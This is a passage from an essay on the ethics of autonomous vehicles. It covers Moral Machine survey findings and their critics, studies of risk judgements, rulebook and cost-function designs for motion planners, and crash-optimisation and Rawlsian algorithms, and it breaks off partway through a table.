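averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes. Because the software mixed those other attributes at random, young groups were no more likely than old ones to be inside the car or crossing legally, so the difference reflects age itself. It came to 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so participants spared the young about three times in four.

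Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women. They leaned only slightly towards sparing pedestrians over passengers and towards staying on course. Among the individual characters, they spared babies, little girls, little boys and pregnant women the most.

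An average effect above zero does not mean that most people hold the preference. Suppose that 40 people in every 100 always spare the fitter group, while the other 60 consider everything else first and spare the less fit only to break a tie. The average effect will favour the fit even though most people lean the other way, because the 40 apply their preference every time and the 60 hardly ever do.

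To compare cultures, the researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar patterns across the nine effects. They found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Their preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Here participants had stronger preferences for women, the young, the fit and people of higher status, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

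The clusters mostly share the same preferences but differ in how strongly they hold them. The method put all nine effects on a common scale before grouping the countries, so disagreement over a weak preference counted as much as disagreement over a strong one. Still, participants from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers.

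The participants were people who came across a popular website and chose to take part. A sample of millions nearly removes random error, but it does not correct for this self-selection. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their participants probably resemble the internet-connected enthusiasts who will adopt the cars early. The results may therefore help a company that wants to understand its customers, but they are less useful to a regulator, because a car can also hit people who would never ride in one.

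### Whether people want the car to choose at all

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine's design had produced some of its results, since participants who thought sex or status should not count had no way to say so. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples designed to resemble each country's population. About half had to choose, for example, between a car programmed to save women and one programmed to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally, and this was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. On the question about sex, 87.7 per cent of those who had to choose saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

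In another survey, 89.9 per cent of respondents preferred a car that based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also used personal characteristics.

The Moral Machine team replied to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*. They pointed out that the first two options used the word "kill" but the third did not, and that the third would sound much worse if it described a car that should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Even so, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1 per cent would spare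 people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

The reply also brought in unpublished data. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes, and the midpoint meant treating both sides equally. The results from 585,531 users compare with their choices in the game as follows:

| Attribute | Tended to spare in the game | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Favours humans |
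| Number | The larger group | Favours more lives |
| Age | The young | Favours the young |
| Law | Those crossing legally | Favours those crossing legally |
| Social status | Higher status | Equal |
| Fitness | The fit | Equal |
| Sex | Women | Equal |
| Position | Pedestrians | Equal |
| Manoeuvre | Staying on course | No preference |

When users set the sliders, they rejected the preference about status that their earlier choices had shown. But each slider started at the position the software had estimated from those choices, which may have biased the answers towards it.

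The Moral Machine team added that anyone who wanted an age-blind car could have ignored age while playing. Evidently most did not. Choices that ignore age cancel out on average, so an effect of 0.49 means that at most 51 per cent of choices can have ignored it. But a person can, without contradiction, save the child when a game forces her to pick and still think that no manufacturer should program a car to look for children. Players had to choose who should die, whereas Bigman and Gray ask whether the car should choose on the basis of age. A regulator deciding what the software may take into account needs an answer to that question.

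An instruction to treat people equally still leaves open what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. A car that must hit either a man or a woman can be impartial by choosing at random, by alternating from one crash to the next, or by staying on course. Sometimes it needs to combine two rules. If staying on course would kill a mother and her child, while swerving left or right would kill only one of them, the car could first rule out staying on course and then choose at random between left and right.

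In one study, 102 participants compared picking a victim by age, sex or status with each of three impartial rules. They chose staying on course 76 per cent of the time, random choice 67 per cent and alternation 61 per cent. Support for impartiality was 90 per cent for sex and 74 per cent for status, but only 41 per cent for age, where the other 59 per cent would save the child. Bigman and Gray had earlier found that 77 per cent favoured treating young and old equally with their original wording, and 61 per cent with a neutral wording. The sample is small and the wordings differ too much for an exact comparison, but support for ignoring age seems to shrink as the question spells out what that would involve.

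### When the outcome is only probable

All of these surveys specify exactly who will die. Several experiments have tested whether people's judgements change, as Nyholm and Smids would expect, when the outcome is uncertain.

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,638 people for *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*. In the first, a car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either might lead to a collision with a different road user. Participants took the probabilities of a collision into account when they knew them, but many treated staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected harm. Mobility Lab's summary of the study reports that 70 per cent favoured staying in the lane when the danger to a bystander was unknown. When staying was the more dangerous option, 66 per cent wanted an automated car to swerve,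 and 75 per cent wanted a human driver to.

In the second experiment, participants judged the car after it had hit somebody. The outcome affected their opinion of staying in the lane less than their opinion of swerving. This finding would be useful to a manufacturer that has to defend its car's behaviour after a death.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, added probabilities to the trolley problem. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes the three studies, in which 1,011 Americans each judged one case. When the outcomes were certain, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people towards one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, 91 per cent would still divert it. As that chance rose to 20, 50 and then 80 per cent, support fell at each step, ending at 49 per cent.

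At that last step, the trolley has a 20 per cent chance of killing five people, which is one death on average (5 × 0.2 = 1). Diverting it also kills one person, so the expected deaths were equal at the point where participants split almost evenly. But not all participants were simply minimising expected deaths. Support for diverting the trolley had already dropped when the chance of escape was 50 per cent, even though going straight would then kill 2.5 people on average.

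In the version closest to driving, an empty car approached a narrow stretch with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1 per cent, while the chance of hitting the five ranged from 0.2 to 1 per cent. People gave almost the same answers as they did for the trolley. This counts against the idea that ordinary people judge small risks and certain deaths by different principles, but it doesn't show that they are right to judge both in the same way.

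Krügel also reports a study of everyday driving with 1,807 people in Germany. On a screen, they moved a driverless car sideways between two other road users. Moving it closer to one made it more likely to hit that one, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. On average, participants moved the car away from the middle to leave more room for the vehicle with more people in it. They did so even when they pictured themselves inside the driverless car, although people in the 2015 surveys had wanted to buy cars that protected them no matter what. Presumably, people find it easier to accept a slightly higher risk for a stranger's sake than to agree to die. Participants gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant.

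Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared the risk preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found them "strikingly similar". The Moral Machine's clusters, by contrast, differ a good deal over age, sex and status. The contrast may come from the questions asked, since Krügel's German task varied the number of passengers and the type of vehicle.

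People also care about what a car does after a crash. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian several metres after hitting her. Krügel describes an experiment in which 1,138 Americans chose between two manoeuvres. In some versions, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after only one of the manoeuvres. This significantly changed which manoeuvre participants chose, even though it didn't affect who died.

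Veljko Dubljević's group thinks that adding probabilities to trolley cases is not enough. In *Moral Judgment in Realistic Traffic Scenarios* (2023), Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Dubljević object that trolley cases leave out the driver's character and the minor incidents that make up most traffic. They propose studying ordinary events, such as running a red light, and separately varying the driver's intentions, the act itself and its consequences. If each can be good or bad, a single incident has eight versions. Researchers can then see whether people forgive a well-meant but dangerous act, or condemn one that happened to do no damage. These judgements are closer to those a court or insurer makes about a driver.

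### Language models and the same dilemmas

Researchers now put driving dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and compare the answers with people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models come closer to the human preferences in the Moral Machine, and that the improvement follows a power law, meaning that each doubling in size brings roughly the same proportional gain.

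A model that matches the human data more closely does not necessarily make better moral judgements. The data include a preference for people of higher status, which the participants themselves rejected when they set the sliders, and a model that matched the data perfectly would reproduce that bias.

The answers also depend on whom the model is told to imitate. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave models descriptions of people from different social groups. The models' choices varied more between these personas than real people's choices do, and political identity had the largest effect. Among human participants in the Moral Machine, none of the six personal details that Awad and colleagues examined, including politics, religion and income, reversed any preference. A company that used a model instead of a public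 survey would therefore risk exaggerating how much groups disagree.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses the passenger-sacrifice dilemmas from the 2015 surveys to test language models that its researchers fine-tuned. The instructions state that the experiment is hypothetical and that nobody is harmed. The model replies with numbers on a scale. These ratings are weak evidence of what a car would do, because a motion planner compares paths rather than rating dilemmas.

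### From a majority preference to a rule

A majority preference would justify a rule only if it met several conditions. The preference would have to be stable enough that rewording the question did not reverse it. The people surveyed would have to resemble those the rule might harm. The rule would have to fit situations that cars actually encounter and use facts that their sensors can establish. The majority would also need the right to decide the matter, which a survey cannot establish.

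Saving the greater number comes closest to meeting these conditions. The preference for it held when studies added an equality option, used sliders or introduced probabilities. But a car often cannot count the people in another vehicle, and a general preference for saving more lives does not settle Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist, where the car could save more people only by running somebody down. Sparing the young meets the conditions less well, because majority support for it depends on how the question is worded. The preference for saving people of higher status does not meet them, because the people whose choices revealed it disown it.

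Critics concerned about discrimination argue that some preferences should have no weight, however many people share them. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but hardly anybody would conclude that cars should act on it. The game left race out, and anyone who approves of that accepts that a moral judgement has to come before counting people's preferences. They then have to explain why status or sex should be treated differently from race.

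Age is a harder case than race or sex because everyone who is old was once young. A rule that favours children would have protected today's 80-year-old when she was eight. This is a serious argument for treating age separately, but it is an argument about fairness, and its strength doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission rejected age, along with all other personal characteristics, as a basis for choosing whom to protect.

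Others object that the choices are artificial. Krügel summarises several critics who hold that gut reactions to a short scenario are a poor basis for decisions about life and death, and that people's attitudes will change once they have experience of the cars. The studies of risk partly address these objections, since judgements changed only gradually as outcomes became less certain. They do not address Nyholm's complaint that a survey collects preferences without the reasons for them. A survey also gives a carefully considered answer the same weight as a hasty one.

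The researchers who ran these surveys mostly claim less than their critics suggest. Awad and colleagues say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that their data do not settle what societies want. They want policymakers to know what the public expects. For instance, a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. This is sound advice about how to defend a rule after choosing it. Krügel goes a little further and argues that road users should have a say in how cars distribute the risks of traffic.

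The case for following public preferences is most convincing where several rules would be morally acceptable. If a car cannot avoid hitting either a man or a woman, staying in its lane and choosing at random both treat the two impartially. If most people prefer the car to stay in its lane, that is a good reason to program it that way. Public preferences are also a good reason for choosing how much space a car leaves on either side when it passes between a cyclist and a van, provided that neither is left in serious danger.

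## What it means to give a vehicle a moral rule set

If a regulator asks manufacturers for cars that protect pedestrians first, an engineer has to turn that request into something a motion planner can compute. Different ways of doing so make the cars behave differently.

A moral rule set is a set of explicit moral rules that the vehicle applies when it chooses a manoeuvre. An end-to-end network trained on considerate drivers does not have one, because it contains no written instructions. A manufacturer's ethics policy does not qualify either, because the planner never uses it. The vehicle does not have to understand morality to meet this definition.

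### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The American philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts machines by the part that ethics plays in how they work:

- **Ethical impact agents** do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. Moor's examples include cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and the devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground.
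- **Explicit ethical agents** identify and process ethical information in many kinds of situation, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Any car has an ethical impact, and any car with automatic emergency braking is an implicit ethical agent. Nobody in this debate proposes building a full ethical agent. The open question is whether an automated car should be an explicit ethical agent, and it is not obvious what would make it one.

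A planner might add 5 points to a path's score for each unit of closeness to a pedestrian and 2 for each unit of closeness to a cyclist, add points for delay and braking, and pick the path with the lowest total. Nothing in the sum identifies the pedestrian weight as moral or sets it apart from the weight on delay, and the engineers settled every conflict between the two when they chose the numbers. That makes the car look like an implicit agent. But the pedestrian weight applies to any scene with a pedestrian, including scenes nobody foresaw, whereas Moor's implicit agents respond automatically to fixed situations. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) leaves room to call the car either implicit or explicit. He says that an explicit agent may merely act as if it had general principles, and that the difference between implicit and explicit is sometimes a matter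 of degree.

"Implicit" is probably the better label, since the planner never adjusts its principle to fit the facts. It still has a moral rule set, though a very short one, because somebody wrote down whom to protect and the planner uses that instruction. A vehicle can therefore have a moral rule set without being an explicit ethical agent. The objection that machines cannot reason about ethics applies to explicit agents, but not to a number in a cost function. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, likewise think it more pressing to ask what kind of ethical decision-making machines can engage in than whether a machine can be a moral agent or a legal person.

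Moor thinks that if we stopped at implicit agents, we would be "content with too little". He would judge a robot's ethical competence mainly by the justifications it could give for its decisions. A planner that adds up costs can report only a total, but some other forms of rule would let it report more.

### Constraints, costs, rankings and learned preferences

An engineer could write "protect pedestrians first" in at least four ways.

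| Form | What the planner does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Discards every path that hits a pedestrian | There may be no path left |
| Weighted cost | Adds a large penalty for coming close to a pedestrian | Enough delay or discomfort can outweigh the penalty |
| Ranked rule | Compares paths on harm to pedestrians, and considers anything else only to break a tie | A tiny gain for a pedestrian outweighs any loss lower down |
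| Learned preference | Follows a pattern learned from people's choices between manoeuvres | Nobody can simply read what it has learned |

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) relate cost functions and constraints to moral theory. A cost function is consequentialist because it judges each path by its results and lets a good result offset a bad one. A constraint resembles a duty because no benefit can justify breaking it.

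They doubt that a single cost function could capture all of a car's ethics. It would have to predict injuries from sensor data that may not show which way a pedestrian is facing. It could also create bad incentives. In an example they take from Goodall, a car penalises helmet use by hitting the motorcyclist who is wearing one, because he is more likely to survive. Engineers also cannot set the priorities simply by making a collision a million times more costly than a jerk of the steering wheel, because costs of such different sizes can make the optimisation unstable and the steering erratic.

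Gerdes and Thornton treat avoiding collisions as a constraint and write three rules in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would mean hitting a person or a vehicle. The planner only has to sort objects into categories, not estimate injuries. Gerdes and Thornton concede that the results will sometimes be worse overall, for example when the car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, but think society might accept this in exchange for clear rules. The rules would be harder to defend if a car could avoid brushing a pedestrian at walking pace only by steering head-on into a family's car.

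When no path satisfies every constraint, their planner uses very large penalties, which engineers call soft constraints. These also matter in ordinary traffic. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and cannot continue, but if they are soft, it goes round as long as the other lane is clear.

Soft constraints bring back some of the trading that hard constraints ruled out. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a research planner from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine kinds of driving rule into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The penalty for breaking rules is

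penalty = ρ₁s₁² + ρ₂s₂² + ρ₃s₃² + ρ₄s₄²

where each *s* measures how far a path breaks the rules in one tier, and each weight *ρ* is far larger than the next. Because the formula squares the violations, very small ones cost almost nothing. Suppose the safety weight is 10,000 and the comfort weight is 1. A safety violation of 0.01 then costs 1 point and a comfort violation of 2 costs 4, so the planner accepts the slight loss of safety for a smoother ride. Hajieghrary and his colleagues say plainly that their weights create a bias towards the right priorities and do not guarantee them.

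The planner makes a new plan ten times a second and records how far it broke each rule, so its decisions can be inspected. In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it kept the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the recorded human drivers, although it did worse on some rules, including speed limits. It puts safety above comfort, but its collision rule uses the same formula for every road user it tracks, so it doesn't put one person above another. Some people would say this is all the moral content a planner needs.

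### How a rulebook compares two paths

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents rulebooks, a stricter way to set priorities developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone slows down as much as possible. No outcome is off limits, because the car must still act when every outcome is terrible.

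The rulebook also says which rules have priority over which. This order can be partial, which means that it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if

for every rule *r* with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule *r′* with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, wherever *x* does worse than *y*, it must make up for this by doing better on something more important.

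Suppose a parked lorry blocks part of the lane and its driver is unloading beside it. The car can stay in the lane and pass close to him, or cross a solid centre line to give him more room. The scores are invented.

| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a person (impact speed in km/h) | 0 | 0 |
| Leave people a 1.5 m gap (metres missing) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line (metres driven over it) | 0 | 12 |

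If the rules rank in the order shown, crossing the solid line is strictly better than squeezing past. Crossing does worse only on the line rule, and it does better on the gap rule, which ranks higher, so it is at least as good as squeezing past. Squeezing past does worse on the gap rule, and nothing makes up for that, because the only higher rule is the one about hitting people, where the two paths tie. Squeezing past would be better if the line rule ranked above the gap rule. It would also be better, whatever the order of the lower two rules, if a cyclist were coming the other way and crossing meant hitting her.

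If the rulebook puts the rule about hitting people first but does not rank the other two rules against each other, the two paths cannot be compared, and the manufacturer may choose between them. Censi and his colleagues see this as an advantage, since a regulator could fix the few priorities it cares about and leave the rest open. But the planner needs a complete order by the time the car is on the road, so someone eventually has to set the remaining priorities.

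A weighted sum treats the same choice differently. At 20 penalty points per metre of missing gap and 1 per metre driven over the line, squeezing past scores 14 and crossing scores 12, so the car crosses. If a longer lorry meant driving 15 metres over the line, the car would squeeze past the driver instead. A ranking avoids that odd result but produces another, because with the gap rule on top, the car would drive 100 metres over a solid line to give someone one more centimetre of space.

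The problem gets worse once the scores are probabilities, because nearly every path carries some risk of a collision. Two paths would hardly ever tie on the top rule, so the lower rules would rarely affect the choice. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule an acceptable level of risk and counts only the excess above it. If the limit for collisions is one in a million, paths with risks of one in two million and one in five million both score zero, and the planner compares them on the next rule. Choosing that limit is part of the wider question of how to share out risk.

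One of nuTonomy's experiments shows how much can depend on a single priority. The planner of a test car received data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car was doing 34 km/h and could not avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. By the planner's measure, this crash was faster, so the rule reduced the company's liability but made the impact harder. Because the rulebook states this priority explicitly, people who disagree about whether it is right can debate that specific rule.

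Censi and his colleagues reported that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that it would take about 200 to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Writing a rulebook by hand is top-down design, in which engineers start from principles and program the machine to apply them. In bottom-up design, they start from examples or rewards and let the machine learn. Hybrid designs combine the two. *Artificial morality* (2005) discusses all three as strategies for making machines act as if they were moral agents, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen later used the same division in a book. According to *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they set a modest standard, under which a machine has "functional morality" if it regulates its behaviour in light of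 the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. It need not be conscious.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* supports top-down design partly because people can predict what the machine will do and examine how it reached a decision. Both matter for a vehicle that regulators must approve and courts may have to judge. But general principles are hard to apply to particular traffic situations. "Minimise harm", for example, does not specify how far along a chain of consequences to count harm. If the car brakes hard, the driver behind may run into it, and the resulting jam may hold up an ambulance.

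The rules also work only on facts that somebody thought to represent. Computer scientists first met this difficulty as the frame problem in logic, which asks how a program given a description of what an action changes can infer that everything else stays the same. They have largely solved that technical problem. The broader problem is deciding which of the countless facts about a scene are relevant to the decision. For example, a person standing in the road with one hand raised may be hailing a taxi, waving to a friend or, if she is in police uniform, ordering the car to stop. A planner that represents her only as a "pedestrian" would drive past the officer, leaving her plenty of room.

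Moor thinks the lack of common sense is probably the most serious objection to ethical robots. He answers that a robot might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. This answer suits a Level 4 car, which drives only in conditions its makers chose, but city streets still present a fairly wide range of situations.

Bottom-up design does not need a complete list of relevant facts, because a network can pick up cues that no engineer wrote down, though it can also pick up the wrong ones. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training data were on marked crossings, the network might learn to slow down for the markings rather than the people. The developers would find out only by testing it on people who cross elsewhere. Dilemma cases are scarce in the training data, and there is no agreed way to tell whether the network has learned to handle them correctly.

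Censi and his colleagues propose a hybrid in which the rules that protect people are written by hand and rank highest, while the car learns lesser rules from local traffic, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. They argue that even malicious data could not compromise safety, because the car uses the learned rules only to choose between paths that tie on the higher ones. This protection depends on the hand-written rules being right and on the sensors correctly detecting what is in the road.

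### The robot that rescued neither

An explicit rule can also fail because of how the machine applies it, as a small experiment in Bristol shows. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Every half-second, the robot simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and scored the danger to itself and to others. In their example, a fall into a hole counts as 10 and a low-speed collision as 4. If the robot stands still while a person walks towards the hole, the robot scores 0 and the person 10. If it moves into her path, they collide and both score 4.

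Under the rule, if the human was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took the action least dangerous for the human. Another robot played the human, and a marked square on the floor served as the hole. When one "human" was in danger, the robot intercepted it every time.

Then the team added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the same work, gives the results of 33 runs:

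| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Rescued one | 16 |
| Rescued both | 3 |
| Rescued neither | 14 |

In the runs where the robot rescued neither, it had time to save one, but it started towards one, turned towards the other, and ran out of time. Winfield says that the robot "dithers". The simulator started over every half-second with no memory of the last decision, so when the two were in nearly equal danger, a slight change in their positions could reverse the choice. The successes were largely luck, because small random differences between the runs put one of the two in danger first.

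A car's planner also replans many times a second, so it could in principle waver between two nearly equal paths in the same way. The usual engineering remedy is to penalize changes in steering and speed from one moment to the next, as the Torc planner does to keep the ride smooth. Winfield's team could have added a tie-breaking rule but chose not to, because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That may be too scrupulous. Under most moral theories, it would be acceptable to choose at random which of the two to rescue and stick to the choice, and this would surely be better than rescuing neither, as happened in 14 of 33 runs.

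The experiment also shows why so many designs are consequentialist. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that a simulator can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental attempt to teach a driving module two moral theories with the help of human feedback. The module is a small neural network meant to override the car's normal driving when braking cannot prevent a collision. Its input is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. It can keep going, swerve left or swerve right.

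The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and labelled each with the answer they thought each theory required. The "utilitarian" answer was the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to keep going.

Separately, two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, looked at pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each manoeuvre a score *R* that predicted their choices:

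probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. The driving module then trained on the scenarios two million times, adjusting its choices to increase its reward. The reward model's estimate of the raters' preferences made up 70 per cent of the reward, and basic safety terms made up the rest.

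The Kantian version learned to keep going. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the training worked, since a module that ignored its input would have got every answer right. The utilitarian version chose the labelled answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the module had faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

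The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The researchers stress that there were only two raters. The trained module sometimes swerved right but never left, even though left was the labelled answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A human reluctance to swerve should affect both directions. It seems at least as likely that the reward model overfitted a small dataset, and the researchers' plots show signs of this.

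The labels are also questionable. A utilitarian would count passengers as well as pedestrians. A Kantian objects to using a person merely as a means, but a car that swerves into someone is not using that person as a means, just as diverting the trolley does not use the man on the side track. Perhaps most importantly for a real car, the module cannot brake. Braking makes a crash slower even when it cannot prevent it, and Davnall's argument for braking in a straight line depends on this.

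### Where a rule could sit in an end-to-end model

For all its faults, the Ethical Decision Head shows several places where developers could add an explicit rule to a network that has none.

Developers could put the rule into the reward during training. Mbrice and colleagues included a 100-point penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, although it was off by default. A penalty makes the forbidden manoeuvre less likely, but the finished network contains only tendencies shaped by the rule, not the rule itself, so it may still perform the manoeuvre in an unfamiliar scene.

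They could also block certain outputs. The researchers disabled two of the same module's possible actions, "brake" and "accelerate", by subtracting a billion from their scores. This works every time, but the block applies regardless of the situation. It can easily enforce "never swerve", but not "never swerve into a person", which requires the software to know where the people are.

A separate module that takes over in an emergency, as the Ethical Decision Head would, keeps the moral decision in one place where engineers can test it. It also adds a way to fail, because the vehicle has to detect when an emergency has begun, and a false alarm could turn an ordinary stop into a swerve.

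The most promising place for moral rules is probably after the network. The network proposes several paths, and a rulebook ranks them or rejects the unacceptable ones. An engineer could use the record of this step to see afterwards which rules each path broke and by how much. According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, learned planners mostly lack a way to check this. But a rule about pedestrians needs a list of pedestrians, and a pure end-to-end network may turn sensor readings into a path without producing such a list. The developers would then have to run a separate system to detect and label people, and the moral rule would be only as reliable as those labels.

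## Minimising harm and sharing out risk

A planner that ranks collisions needs some measure of how bad each one would be. In crash optimisation, it chooses the collision expected to do the least total harm. Goodall's 2014 paper illustrates how this might work with a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can steer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which would cause a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. This avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane, but the bus has drifted so far that it probably won't. If it doesn't, the vehicles will collide corner to corner, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal impact.

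For each path, the software has to predict the possible outcomes, how likely each one is, and how far to trust these estimates given the quality of the sensor data. It then adds up

expected harm of path X = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

where each *x* is one way the path might turn out, *s* is its severity and *P* is its probability if the car takes that path. With made-up severities on a scale of 0 to 100, the passenger's prospects might look like this:

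| Path | Possible outcomes | Expected harm to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Steer off the bridge | Severe crash (90), certain | 90 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash (50), certain | 50 |
| Squeeze past | No crash (10 per cent) or severe crash (80) | 72 |

The car should hit the bus. But suppose there are nine people on the bus, and each would suffer bruises worth 5 points in any collision. The head-on crash now scores 95 and squeezing past scores more than 110. The car should now drive off the bridge, because nine sets of bruises outweigh a probable death.

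Goodall thinks the probabilities are the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. If the planner measured harm in money, using insurers' estimates, it would choose to hit the cheaper of two cars. He suggested starting with priorities that most people accept, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death, and protecting vulnerable road users first. Where these priorities conflict or don't determine a choice, the car should "brake and evade".

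### The rider with the helmet

Goodall objects to crash optimisation with a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the rider with the helmet would have a 40 per cent chance of dying and the other a 60 per cent chance, a car programmed to minimise the risk of death would hit the rider with the helmet. The philosopher Patrick Lin brought the objection to a wider audience. He compared crash-optimisation software to a weapon's targeting algorithm, because it selects whom to hit by their features.

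The worry that riders would stop wearing helmets is weak, because dilemma cases are rare and a helmet protects its wearer in every other crash. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because the rider who took precautions suffers for the other rider's carelessness, and that would be unfair even if it happened only once.

Developers could prevent this by withholding helmet data from the planner. If the car then hit either rider with equal probability, the average chance of a death would rise from 40 to 50 per cent, so one more person would die in every ten such crashes under the fairer rule. The same problem arises with safer cars, whose occupants are more likely to survive, and with personal characteristics. Goodall cites crash statistics showing that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a comparable crash, and a woman 28 per cent more likely than a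 man of similar age. A planner that used every fact relevant to survival would therefore steer towards young men.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

Adding up harms allows many small injuries to outweigh one large one. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an alternative based on the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position in society they would occupy. He argued that they would choose the rules under which the worst-off person does best, a principle known as maximin.

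Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can brake in its lane and hit them, or swerve and hit a wall. The software estimates each person's chance of survival on each path, then takes the path where the lowest chance is higher.

| Path | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
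|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
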